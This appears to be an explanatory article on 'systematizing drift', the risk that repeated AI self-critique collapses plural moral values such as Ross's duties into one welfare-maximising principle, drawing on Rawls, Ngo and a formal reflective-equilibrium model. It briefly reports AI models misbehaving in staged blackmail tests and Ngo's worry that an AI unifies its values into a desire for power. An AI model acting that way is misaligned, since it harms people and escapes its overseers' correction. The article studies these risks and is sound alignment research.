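# Systematizing drift: how repeated AI self-critique can reduce plural moral values to one principle

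## Considered judgments, moral principles and self-critique loops

Systematizing drift is a possible failure of AI systems that revise their own moral views. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) can criticise its moral answers for inconsistency and rewrite them, many times over. If each round tends to make the answers simpler and more uniform, the model may end with a single principle, such as always maximising total welfare. Its answers will then be highly consistent with one another, but they may no longer match judgments that careful people hold, such as the judgment that a promise matters even when breaking it would do slightly more good. The problem relates both to an old dispute in moral philosophy about simple theories and particular convictions, and to training methods in which models critique their own output.

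### Judgments and principles

The American philosopher John Rawls introduced the term "considered judgment" for a moral judgment made in conditions favourable to judging well. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains the three conditions Rawls set. The person must be able to reach the right decision, which includes being reasonably well informed. The circumstances must allow it, so the person should not be frightened or upset. The person must also want to get the answer right, which is doubtful if they stand to gain from one answer. A considered judgment may concern a single case or be quite general, as in Rawls's example of a firm one, that racial discrimination is unjust.

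A general judgment can look exactly like a principle, but the two play different roles. Judgments are what a person thinks, while a principle is a proposed summary of those judgments. A good principle should also explain the judgments and extend them to new cases.

Reflective equilibrium is Rawls's name for a method of fitting judgments and principles together, and also for the state in which they fit. A person starts with some initial judgments, looks for principles that would account for them, and finds that the match is imperfect. The person then changes a principle here and a judgment there, taking into account whatever arguments bear on the matter, until the two sides agree. Neither side has the last word. Philosophers differ on how much protection the initial judgments deserve: in Knight's account, Catherine Elgin grants them a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows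 a change of mind as complete as a religious conversion. Both accept that a person may overturn an initial judgment, and Elgin adds that this requires a reason. (Formal models of the process now exist, and a later section works through one.)

### One principle or several

Moral philosophers also disagree about how many basic principles there are. Monists think morality rests on one, while pluralists think it rests on several that do not reduce to one another or to anything deeper. PhilPapers' *Value Pluralism* gives utilitarianism as an example of monism and the ethics of W. D. Ross as an example of pluralism. The two are useful to compare because Ross wrote with utilitarians in mind.

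Utilitarians believe that an act is right if it produces the best total outcome. In the version that matters most here, the total is aggregate welfare, the sum of how well everyone's life goes. Against this, Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, offered a list of basic duties, which he did not claim to be complete:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie
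- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude: returning the services of others
- justice: preventing a distribution of happiness that does not match merit
- beneficence: making other people's lives better
- self-improvement: becoming more virtuous or more intelligent
- non-maleficence: not injuring others

Ross called these *prima facie* duties. Each one counts for or against an act, but none settles the matter alone. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and passes an accident on the way. That person should stop and help. On Ross's account, the promise still counts, but the duty to relieve distress outweighs it. He gave no formula for weighing duties. One studies the situation and forms an opinion about which duty is more pressing, and that opinion may be mistaken.

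Ross disagrees most sharply with the utilitarians about whether a slightly better outcome justifies breaking a promise. In an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good for him, while breaking it would produce 101 units for James, to whom you have promised nothing. A utilitarian must favour James. Ross thought that almost nobody would agree, and that it takes a far larger difference to justify breaking a promise.

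One utilitarian answer is that broken promises erode trust, and that this loss tips the total back in Edward's favour. Ross replied that one can stipulate a case in which the total still comes out slightly against keeping the promise after counting every such effect. W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a critic writing in the 1930s, pressed him with different examples. In one, Chuck has promised to replace a string on Peter's violin, and Peter then falls ill and can never play again. Most people would say that Chuck is no longer bound, and utilitarians can easily explain this, since keeping the promise would now do no good. Ross had to say that both men had silently understood that the promise would lapse in such circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats the dispute as less one-sided than Ross did, and the example of Edward and James arguably does not by itself refute utilitarianism.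 A utilitarian can also accept the awkward verdict in that case and conclude that common opinion about promises needs correcting.

The examples reflect a disagreement about what a moral theory is for. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a philosopher should look for unity of principle and correct ordinary moral thinking along the way. Ross thought that fitting the facts mattered more than simplicity, and he took the facts to be the convictions of thoughtful people. He did simplify his theory later by absorbing justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which left five duties. He was also willing to discard a conviction if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection, but not merely to make the theory neater.

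Ross's list of duties already includes something close to the utilitarian principle, because on his fuller account beneficence is a duty to produce as much good as possible. A person can therefore get most of the way from Ross to utilitarianism just by deleting other duties. Each deletion makes the theory shorter and removes some conflicts between duties. This is attractive because a list without rules for weighing duties leaves hard cases open. Rawls complained that such a view was "but half a conception".

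### How a self-critique loop works

In a self-critique loop, a model criticises and revises its own answers or principles, then starts again from the result. The method became prominent with *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers, so they replaced the labels with a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

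In the first stage, the researchers give a model a prompt that invites a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model complies. They then ask it to identify ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes a critique, for example that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be a crime. Next, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. Because the revised answer has the same format as the first one, the model can critique and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran four revisions on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles each time, and then trained a fresh model on the revised answers.

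In the second stage, the trained model produces pairs of answers, and an AI model uses a principle to pick the better answer in each pair. These choices train a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often.

Some of the results bear on moral revision. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. When the researchers read samples, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later gains were harder to see. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Increasing the number of principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness score. This is not very surprising, since many of the 16 principles were much the same, but it means the score would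 not have shown if principles had gone missing. When Bai and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for too long, the model became too harsh or padded its answers with stock reassurance, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Later work has kept the basic sequence but varied its parts. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses just three prompts, which have the model write an answer, list the changes required under a single principle, and revise the answer using only that list. The revised answers then serve as training data. In *Open Character Training* (2025), people write a constitution by hand, and in the last stage the model learns from introspective text it has generated.

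In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, replacing a list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons. Claude uses the document to generate training conversations, responses and rankings of responses, and Anthropic can train later versions of Claude on them. The loop can therefore run from one generation of models to the next, as well as within one conversation.

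*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one such pipeline in detail. Claude drafts a request from a user who faces an ethical difficulty, improves the draft, and answers it. It then rereads the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit. The team trained models on the finished conversations and measured how often they misbehaved in staged temptations, such as an opportunity for blackmail. When the team left out the final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent, which the paper describes as a nineteenfold difference. Self-revision against a written text can evidently reduce misconduct a great deal. However, the experiment covered only flagrant misconduct by one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the team did not examine whether the rewriting narrowed the range of moral considerations in the answers.

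In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorising than in its ethical practice, and hopes Claude will be sensitive to many kinds of consideration. It does not ask for a single moral theory. These are aims, and Anthropic warns of a gap between its intentions and how its models behave.

In both Constitutional AI and the Claude pipeline, people write the principles and the model revises only its answers. A loop in which the model may also rewrite the principles is the kind that could most directly turn a list like Ross's into one rule. But fixed principles are not a complete safeguard. *Reflect* (2026) describes adapting an earlier self-revision method and finding that the model sometimes based its feedback on standards it had probably absorbed in earlier training, such as general helpfulness, instead of the constitution it was given. Rewording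 the prompts reduced the problem.

### What a loop can score without an answer key

Moral questions, unlike arithmetic, have no agreed answer key, so a developer may be tempted to rely on scores that need only the model's own output. Three such scores are available. Here, v<sub>t</sub>(c) is the model's verdict on case c in round t, and p<sub>t</sub>(c) is the verdict that follows from the principles it states in that round.

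- Agreement among verdicts is the share of pairs of equivalent cases c and d for which v<sub>t</sub>(c) = v<sub>t</sub>(d). Two wordings of the same dilemma would be such a pair.
- Agreement with principles is the share of cases for which v<sub>t</sub>(c) = p<sub>t</sub>(c).
- Stability is the share of cases for which v<sub>t</sub>(c) = v<sub>t−1</sub>(c), so that a model which has stopped changing its mind scores 100 per cent.

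The first two are coherence scores. A second model often does the scoring. For example, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a model judge, checked against human raters, that compares how well answers conform to whatever principles the user supplies.

Coherence scores are useful because when two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But the scores don't show which one, and none of the three formulas includes the correct verdict on c.

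The example of Edward and James shows what can go wrong. Take three cases. In the original, the model's verdict is to keep the promise. In the accident case, it is to stop and help. In a version of the original without any promise, it is to produce the 101 units for James. If the model's stated principle is to produce the most good, two of the three verdicts fit. The model can repair the mismatch by reversing its verdict about the promise, or by keeping that verdict and adding a principle that a promise outweighs a small difference in good. Either repair raises agreement with principles to three out of three, and either may then remain unchanged for any number of rounds. The two repaired models have identical scores, but they contradict each other about Edward, so they cannot both be right. A model that consistently chose the *least* total welfare would do just as well on all three measures.

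Another difficulty with measuring agreement among verdicts is that somebody has to decide which cases are equivalent. The first and third cases above differ only in that one contains a promise. If the scorer counts only the amount of good, the cases are equivalent, and a model that treats them differently loses marks for inconsistency. Ross would say the model is right to distinguish them.

Putting the principles in writing doesn't help much either. The constitutions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) include rules to be honest and avoid harm, but also rules to prefer certain listed cheeses and be pro-America. The experimenters chose the last two because the model had no such preferences beforehand, which made it easy to see how well the training had worked. A high score on the cheese rule is good evidence that the training worked, but it is no evidence that the listed cheeses are better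 than others.

Philosophers raised the same objection to reflective equilibrium long before anyone applied it to machines. Richard Brandt complained that the method amounts to reshuffling one's prejudices, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report in *Reflective equilibrium*. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give an example that illustrates the worry, in which Oona is trying to decide what makes a distribution of wealth just. A roughly utilitarian principle fits most of her convictions, and she can make her beliefs coherent by adopting it and giving up two others, that hard work deserves a reward and that people's economic choices deserve respect. She can also reach coherence by adopting a principle closer to Rawls's and adjusting several convictions slightly, which keeps the substance of both. She chooses the second option because, even before she began revising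 her beliefs, she was more confident of those two convictions than of the metaphysical argument against them.

Defenders of the method reply that the process provides the justification, because a view that has survived a person's weighing of a wide range of principles and arguments is usually more credible than one that has not. This is reasonable, but a coherence score measures only how well the resulting views fit together, not the quality of the reflection that produced them. Stability does not measure that quality either. In simulations by Andreas Freivogel, which Brun and colleagues summarise, even a single agent starting from the same views does not always reach the same equilibrium, because the rules leave some choices open. A stable result therefore shows only that the agent has reached one of the possible equilibria.

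Bai and colleagues checked their revisions against human judgments from outside the loop. They scored successive revisions with preference models trained on human comparisons and had crowdworkers judge the finished assistants. But they cautioned that the preference models' scores become less reliable at the high end, which is where repeated revision pushes them. For moral verdicts, the nearest thing to an outside check is the set of considered judgments from which the revision started. A loop that compares its current verdicts only with its current principles leaves out this check.

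## What systematizing drift is, and what it is not

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) gave that name to the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples or special cases of a simpler, broader value. Ngo took the pattern from science, where physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A simpler scientific theory must still match the data, and in value systematization the agent's existing values and goals take the place of the data. Ngo calls the wish to preserve these values and goals conservatism, and he thinks an agent that revises its values has to trade conservatism off against simplicity.

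Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they gave none. But utilitarians also have to accept some verdicts that most people reject, so Ngo thinks the theory appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. One commenter on his post thought this was still too generous and preferred to call utilitarianism an "attempted" systematization, because it gives up too much to balance simplicity and conservatism wisely. Ngo's other examples require giving up less. Someone with many separate worries about damage to nature, for instance, may come to think of herself as an environmentalist and keep all of those worries.

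Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about ethics, had earlier described nearly the same thing as "moral simplification", and he noted the resemblance in a comment on Ngo's post. Dai argued that people look for a small set of principles that fits their strongest moral intuitions, then explain away or ignore the intuitions that don't fit. He added that adopting such a system seems to weaken or even remove the conflicting intuitions. Dai assumes that some intuitions will not fit the system, whereas Ngo's definition also allows for simplifications that lose nothing. Dai's remark about weakening also suggests that people may find the loss hard to notice in themselves, because once an intuition has faded, the theory no longer seems to conflict with anything.

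Another commenter asked Ngo why an agent would do this. If it values X, Y and Z, learning that a simple value W would generate all three gives it no reason to care about W. It might use W as a shortcut for planning, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that an agent with two duties has no procedure for cases in which they conflict, and often no settled view of what counts as breaching one of them. It can keep its values as they are, but then it can't use them to decide what to do in many situations. This answer is only partly convincing, because although it gives a reflective agent a reason to settle conflicts among its values, the agent could do that by adding an exception, as a further commenter pointed out, and exceptions don't reduce the number of values. The motive is clearer in a self-critique loop, because the developer prompts the model to find and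 remove inconsistencies.

Ngo describes two ways a neural network's values might become systematic. Training favours simple solutions, so it may simplify the values without any deliberation. Or a model may reason about which new values would best unify its current ones, and training may then build the conclusion into the network. A self-critique loop whose output becomes training data works in the second way. Ngo mainly worries that an AI system will unify values such as curiosity and access to tools into a desire for power over the world. People may be slower to notice a problem if a model instead ends up with "maximise total welfare", because that is a respectable moral theory.

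### Three conditions

Ngo does not think systematization is always bad, and his term covers good and bad cases alike. Systematizing drift is a name for bad ones. A process of revision counts as systematizing drift if all of the following are true:

- The model ends with fewer basic principles than it started with.
- Its coherence or stability scores are higher at the end.
- It has abandoned considered judgments without good reason.

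The definition of systematizing drift requires the number of principles to fall, because a model can also become more consistent and morally worse by adding principles. Suppose a model starts with Ross's duties, notices that it has excused several broken promises to strangers, and adds a rule that promises to strangers do not bind. Its verdicts now agree with its principles, but it has lost a judgment worth keeping. This error is serious, but a preference for simple theories did not cause it, so guarding against that preference would not prevent it.

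The definition requires the scores to rise because rising scores hide the failure. If a developer fine-tunes a model on emergency triage alone, the model may stop mentioning promises and count only lives saved, while its answers to other moral questions become erratic. This is not systematizing drift, because a developer who watches the scores will see them drop and investigate.

Without the clause about good reasons, the definition would count all successful moral theorising as drift. Ross shortened his list of duties without giving up promises or gratitude. Some considered judgments should also be given up. A calm and disinterested surgeon might judge that newborns need no pain relief during an operation, but should abandon that judgment on learning that newborns feel pain.

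The relevant number of principles is the number of basic considerations, meaning those that count for or against an act without getting their weight from another consideration. "Do whatever Ross's list requires" is one sentence, but it contains as many principles as the list does. A model that gives weight to promises only because broken promises make people unhappy has one basic consideration, even if it writes down many rules.

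People will disagree about what counts as a good reason. A convinced utilitarian may think there are excellent reasons to give up the judgment about promises, in which case a model that gives it up for those reasons has made a principled simplification. But a neater theory isn't reason enough to drop a judgment, since that would justify every simplification. (Dai suspected that people follow a rule of thumb that treats judgments as errors simply because they don't fit a theory.) Detecting systematizing drift therefore requires examining which judgments the model dropped and why, not just its scores.

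### Six judgments and one principle

For example, suppose a model begins with these six considered judgments, and a self-critique loop proposes "maximise total welfare" as the principle behind them.

| | Initial judgment | What the principle requires | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Save five people rather than one. | Save the five. | Fits |
| J2 | Do not kill a patient for organs that would save five others. | Kill the patient. | Contradicted |
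| J3 | Keep a promise though breaking it would do slightly more good. | Break the promise. | Contradicted |
| J4 | One may save one's own child over two strangers. | Save the strangers. | Contradicted |
| J5 | Respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment. | Treat the patient if that raises the total. | Contradicted |
| J6 | Favour the worse-off patient at a small cost in total benefit. | Favour the better-off patient. | Contradicted |

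The table assumes that the totals already include side effects, such as public fear of hospitals in J2 and the parent's grief in J4. J5 needs a further assumption. On some theories of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so a patient who refuses treatment may be better off without it. The principle still contradicts J5 if the patient's relatives want the treatment so badly that giving it produces the higher total. The principle and J6 usually agree in practice, because money or medicine often does more good for people who are badly off, but they conflict when the better-off patient would gain slightly more.

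Only one of the six initial verdicts agrees with the principle. The model can reverse the other five, so that it favors killing the patient for the organs, breaking the promise, requiring the parent to save the strangers, overriding the refusal and treating the better-off patient. Agreement with principles then rises from one in six to six in six. Nothing needs to change in the next round, so stability is also perfect. But faithfulness, the share of the initial judgments the model still holds, has fallen from six in six to one in six.

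The model could instead have kept all six verdicts and written down a principle for each, such as helping more people, not killing, and keeping promises. That also brings agreement with principles to six in six, and faithfulness stays perfect. As with Edward and James, the coherence scores don't distinguish the two models. If the loop also rewards short theories, the welfare principle scores higher.

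J1 and J2 both set five lives against one, so a scorer that counts only lives will treat them as equivalent. Most people think they differ because the surgeon in J2 kills somebody and uses the body to save the rest. A loop that treats the differing verdicts as an inconsistency and makes them match loses this distinction. It could make them match by approving the killing in J2 or by refusing to save the five in J1, and the score for agreement among verdicts would be equally high.

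The example doesn't prove that all six judgments are correct. Some philosophers think J4 lets parents favour their children too much, and a loop could produce a good argument for that view. The same loop might then reverse J2 only because it was the last verdict that didn't fit. Only the revision of J4 would be a principled simplification, so a sound diagnosis requires checking each judgment separately.

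### Theories, verdicts and reasons

A model's moral outlook can narrow in the theory it states, in its verdicts, or in its reasons for those verdicts, and one of these can change without the others. In J3, for example, a model may say it maximises total welfare but still advise people to keep promises when breaking them would do slightly more good. Its stated theory has collapsed into one principle, but its verdicts have not. Another model may list duties much like Ross's yet recommend breaking a promise whenever that would do more good, so its verdicts follow one principle even though its stated theory is unchanged.

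The least visible change is in the model's reasons. A model may still say that people should keep their promises, but only because broken promises erode trust. Ngo describes a person who starts out valuing honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is useful only as a means, and begins to lie whenever lying helps. Until lying would help, this person behaves exactly like someone who values honesty for its own sake. We can test for the same change with promises by using a case where trust is not at stake, such as a promise to a dying friend that nobody else heard. A model that still values promises for their own sake will give this one some weight.

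A model whose reasons have changed in this way may still give its original verdict on J3. But it has abandoned the more general considered judgment that a promise matters in itself, and the definition also covers general judgments. Utilitarians can reach many familiar verdicts through indirect reasons, so agreement on everyday cases is only weak evidence that the model still holds the original value.

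Existing studies show that language models' theories, verdicts and reasons do not always match. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rates the moral explanations of 13 models on a scale of moral development. Some of the models gave justifications from the top of the scale for choices that belonged near the bottom. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models more than 600 dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes. The models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, and more to outcomes when they chose first and explained afterwards. Someone who read only the explanations given after the choice might conclude that the models had moved towards aggregate welfare, although the researchers had changed only the order of the task.

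Stated values are similarly limited as evidence. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the values in the prompts, which is mildly reassuring about stated theories. But Stroganov measured the prompts' content, not the models' behavior, and a model could go on praising honesty after coming to treat it only as a means.

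### Processes that resemble it

Values can also become simpler by becoming narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. He imagines an AI system that has learned to value acquiring resources in general and is then fine-tuned in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money now gets as much reward as valuing resources, and if it is also simpler, the broader value may disappear. In systematizing drift, by contrast, one value broadens until it replaces the others. The two processes can combine. Ngo points out that once an agent has unified all its values but one, the remaining value looks disproportionately complicated, so dropping it makes the whole set much simpler. A model that had explained every other judgment by total welfare might therefore discard respect for a patient's refusal, even without any argument or evidence against it.

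In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes another kind of simplification, in which the simple value comes from outside. His opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who turned down the opera because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Nguyen says value capture happens when an agent has rich or still unformed values, its surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning without the agent adapting it. His main case is law school rankings. Before a magazine began to publish them, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, and schools pursued different missions. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

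Drift and capture can each occur without the other. A self-critique loop can simplify values even when no metric or institution supplies the result, and an applicant can adopt a ranking without making her views more consistent. The two overlap if a model takes "maximise total welfare" from its training texts and lets it settle everything. Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people come to describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they describe them as before but judge particular cases by the metric. A developer who wants good moral judgment but in practice looks only at a coherence score risks application capture, whether or not the model drifts.

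Nguyen does not object to simple measures as such. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether she feels healthier and drops the tracker if she doesn't, is still judging by her fuller idea of health. Similarly, a hospital would not have reduced its values to one if it used total benefit as a first estimate when allocating beds, then corrected the result when a patient refused treatment or was much worse off than the others.

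Ordinary training can narrow a model's output without any self-critique. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open-weight Olmo 3 models through the stages of training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason step by step, variety fell by 78 per cent on a set of questions about contested values. Yet answers to the same question still contradicted each other more than they agreed, and the researchers could not tell whether this reflected plurality or incoherence. In either case, the model had lost variety without becoming consistent, which is different from systematizing drift. Conversely, a model with a single principle can still express it in varied prose, and a model can weigh seven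 duties the same way every time without reducing them to one.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) produced a loss that looks more like drift. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using everyday questions to which both sides had a reasonable answer. The favoured side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the opposing side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of this ability, but the models still largely favoured the same side by default. The narrowing came from one-sided labels, and the researchers never asked the models to make their views consistent. The outputs may resemble those of a model that has systematized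 its values, so to tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know how the model was trained.

A justified widening of moral concern can look like drift too, because it replaces several local attitudes with one that covers more people. Ngo lists it among the systematizations that are more compatible with conservatism. Suppose someone who cares about suffering in her own town learns about suffering abroad and concludes that her concern never depended on distance. She is justified in giving up her earlier judgment that foreigners' pain counts for less, because she can trace that judgment to ignorance. She can still keep J4, believing that a stranger's child matters as much as her own and that a parent may save their own child first. She would need a further argument to get from "everyone's welfare counts" to "only the total counts."

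### Do AI systems systematize, and do utilitarians?

Ngo calls value systematization very speculative, and he doubts that AI systems will do as much of it as people. People seem to feel the strongest urge to systematize in morality, and hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from a single principle. Human moral philosophy may therefore be a misleading guide to other minds. He also thinks that human brains need to simplify more than artificial networks do, because they are smaller and learn from less data. A large network has room to store many separate values, so he expects early general-purpose AI systems to be more conservative than people about systematizing their values.

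Some current evidence supports him. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three models to answer moral questions using one ethical theory at a time, such as utilitarianism. They varied the framing of each scenario, translated the answers into logical statements, and checked pairs of them for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. Models that contradict themselves this often have not systematized much. But all three were small open-weight models. The framings also brought out slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers may have been reasonable.

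Other measurements suggest that models are more consistent. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the level of every model's justifications varied less across dilemmas than people's does, although a model can argue in the same elevated style for incompatible conclusions. In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025), 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and the largest models produced them less than 1 per cent of the time. This weakens the idea that AI preferences are simply a jumble, but it does not show that larger models have fewer values. An agent that values both welfare and promise-keeping can also avoid cycles, for example by adding a fixed bonus for every kept promise to the total of welfare.

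More importantly, Ngo's reasons for doubt concern what a network will do under ordinary training, whereas a self-critique loop adds outside pressure. Even a model with plenty of room for separate values may merge them if it has to explain in every round why two of its verdicts differ. The contradictions that Nokhiz and colleagues found would give a model many such differences to explain. Neither study tested whether real loops have this effect, since neither had models revise their answers.

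Several commenters on Ngo's post raised a different doubt, about his human example. One suspected that many self-described hardcore utilitarians aren't really utilitarians, but have a somewhat confused verbal part that professes the theory and conflicts with other parts, which it sometimes suppresses. Another compared the professed theory to a map of a person's values, and argued that the values themselves stay unchanged and that someone who follows the map against them will probably feel bad. If even committed utilitarians still love their own children best and keep inconvenient promises, then perhaps systematization mostly changes how people describe their values.

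Ngo said in the same exchange that some people systematize far more than others, even at similar levels of intelligence. The commenter who doubted the hardcore utilitarians also thought that some people have less internal conflict and so act more coherently. Systematization therefore seems to come in degrees, and professed utilitarians may have done it only partly. Even partial systematization can do harm, because a model that gives up only J5 has lost something important to patients.

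A person can't rewrite her habits just by declaring herself a utilitarian. But when developers train a model on its own revised answers, the revisions can reshape the dispositions that produced the original ones. The Claude experiments described earlier, in which removing one rewriting step sharply raised the rate of misconduct, suggest that this influence can be strong, at least for flagrant wrongdoing. A utilitarian who breaks a promise may still feel uneasy, and the unease may lead her to reconsider. If training has removed the corresponding tendency from a model, the model will have no contrary verdict to examine in later rounds of self-critique.

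## A formal model of how revision selects one principle

Coherence scores do not favour one principle over six for the judgments in the previous section, so something else must explain why revision would end with a single principle. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) wrote rules for reflective equilibrium that are exact enough for a computer to follow. They wanted to answer philosophers who suspected that the method was too vague to state consistently. Their paper does not discuss language models, but we can use its rules to trace a revision step by step and find when the agent gives up each judgment.

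### Sentences, judgments and theories

The rules work on a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences about one topic and their negations. On the topic of promises, a pool might contain "Keep the promise to Edward", "Always produce the most good" and the negation of each. A second fixed list contains the valid arguments that connect these sentences. For example, given the amounts of good in Ross's example, "Always produce the most good" implies the negation of "Keep the promise to Edward".

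The agent's judgments, which the paper calls commitments, are the sentences it accepts. The agent may have no view on some sentences. It cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but its judgments may still conflict in less obvious ways. For example, three of them together may rule out a fourth.

A theory is also a set of sentences from the pool, called its principles. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, even a judgment about a single case. Unlike the agent's judgments, a theory must be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

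### The score

Beisbart and colleagues rate each combination of judgments and theory with a score, Z:

Z = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The three weights are never negative and add up to 1. In the formulas for the three parts, N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

- Account is 1 − (a/N)², where a adds up the mismatches between judgments and theory. A judgment that the theory contradicts or does not imply adds 1. A sentence that the theory implies, but on which the agent has no view, adds 0.3.
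- Systematicity is 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences in the theory's content. An empty theory scores 0.
- Faithfulness is 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial judgments the agent no longer accepts.

Because the formulas square the mismatches, the first one lowers the score slightly and each further one lowers it more. Denying an initial judgment lowers faithfulness no more than dropping it does, and adding new judgments doesn't lower it at all. This measure is more lenient than the share of judgments kept, which was used earlier for the six judgments. An agent that loses two of its five judgments in a pool of seven sentences keeps 60 per cent of them but scores 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.92.

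### Why the score never falls

The agent starts from its initial judgments and alternates between two steps. In the first, it holds its judgments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z. In the second, it holds the theory fixed and adopts the judgments that give the highest Z. If several options tie for the highest Z, the agent keeps its current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. It stops when neither step changes anything, a state the paper calls a fixed point.

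The paper proves that Z never falls and that the agent always reaches a fixed point. The agent can always keep its current position, so no step can lower Z. It also stays put when there is a tie, so every change raises Z and the agent never returns to a position it has left. Because the pool is finite, there are only finitely many positions, and the process must stop.

A developer watching this process would see the score rise with every change until the changes stopped. Neither the rise nor the stability would be evidence that the judgments had improved, because the rules guarantee both from any starting point, including a set of appalling judgments. Beisbart and colleagues call the rise in Z progress, and it is progress by the standards built into Z. But faithfulness, one part of Z, can fall while the total rises. It begins at its maximum because the agent starts with its initial judgments,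 so over the whole process it can only stay level or fall.

### Five judgments and two rival principles

To try out the rules, Beisbart and colleagues use a pool of seven sentences, s1 to s7, and their negations. Two of the sentences have many implications:

- s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6.
- s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4.

Sentences s1 and s2 cannot both be true, because they have opposite implications for s4 and s6. The sentences have no moral content, but it may help to think of s1 and s2 as rival principles and s3 to s7 as judgments about cases.

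In the example labelled case C, the agent starts with the five judgments s3 to s7, which are consistent, and none implies another. Neither principle fits all five, because s2 contradicts s4 and leaves s3 open, while s1 contradicts s6 and leaves s7 open. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The table gives the agent's position after each step that changes it, with scores calculated from the formulas above.

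| Step | Principles | Judgments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.9705 |
| 2 | s2, s3 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | s2 | not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.9908 |
| 4 | s2 | not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7 | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.9918 |

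In step 1, adopting all five judgments as principles would give an almost perfect fit but lower systematicity to 0.67. The principle s2 alone has maximum systematicity but does not imply s3 or s4. The best compromise is to add s3 as a second principle, since the two together imply four of the five judgments. The pair s1 and s7 does equally well, so the agent chooses between the pairs at random, and in this run it picks s2 and s3.

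In step 2, the agent brings its judgments into line with the theory. It accepts s2 and not-s1, on which it previously had no view, and reverses s4. Keeping s4 would lower account by as much as reversing it lowers faithfulness, and account has the larger weight. Having no view on s4 would lower faithfulness as much as reversing it does, and would also leave a small gap in account.

Judgments and theory now match exactly, but the process continues. In step 3 the agent drops s3 as a principle. This lowers account by 1/49 and raises systematicity by 1/49, which is a net gain because systematicity has more weight. In step 1, dropping s3 would have lowered account by more than four times as much, because s4 did not fit either and the squared formula penalizes a second mismatch more than the first. The agent has since reversed s4, so that mismatch is gone.

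That leaves s3 with no principle behind it. Dropping it in step 4 raises account by 1/49 but lowers faithfulness by 3/49, because the penalty for losing two judgments is four times the penalty for losing one. After weighting, the gain is 0.35 and the loss is 0.30, in units of 1/49, so the revision drops s3. Moving 0.02 of weight from systematicity to faithfulness would have saved it.

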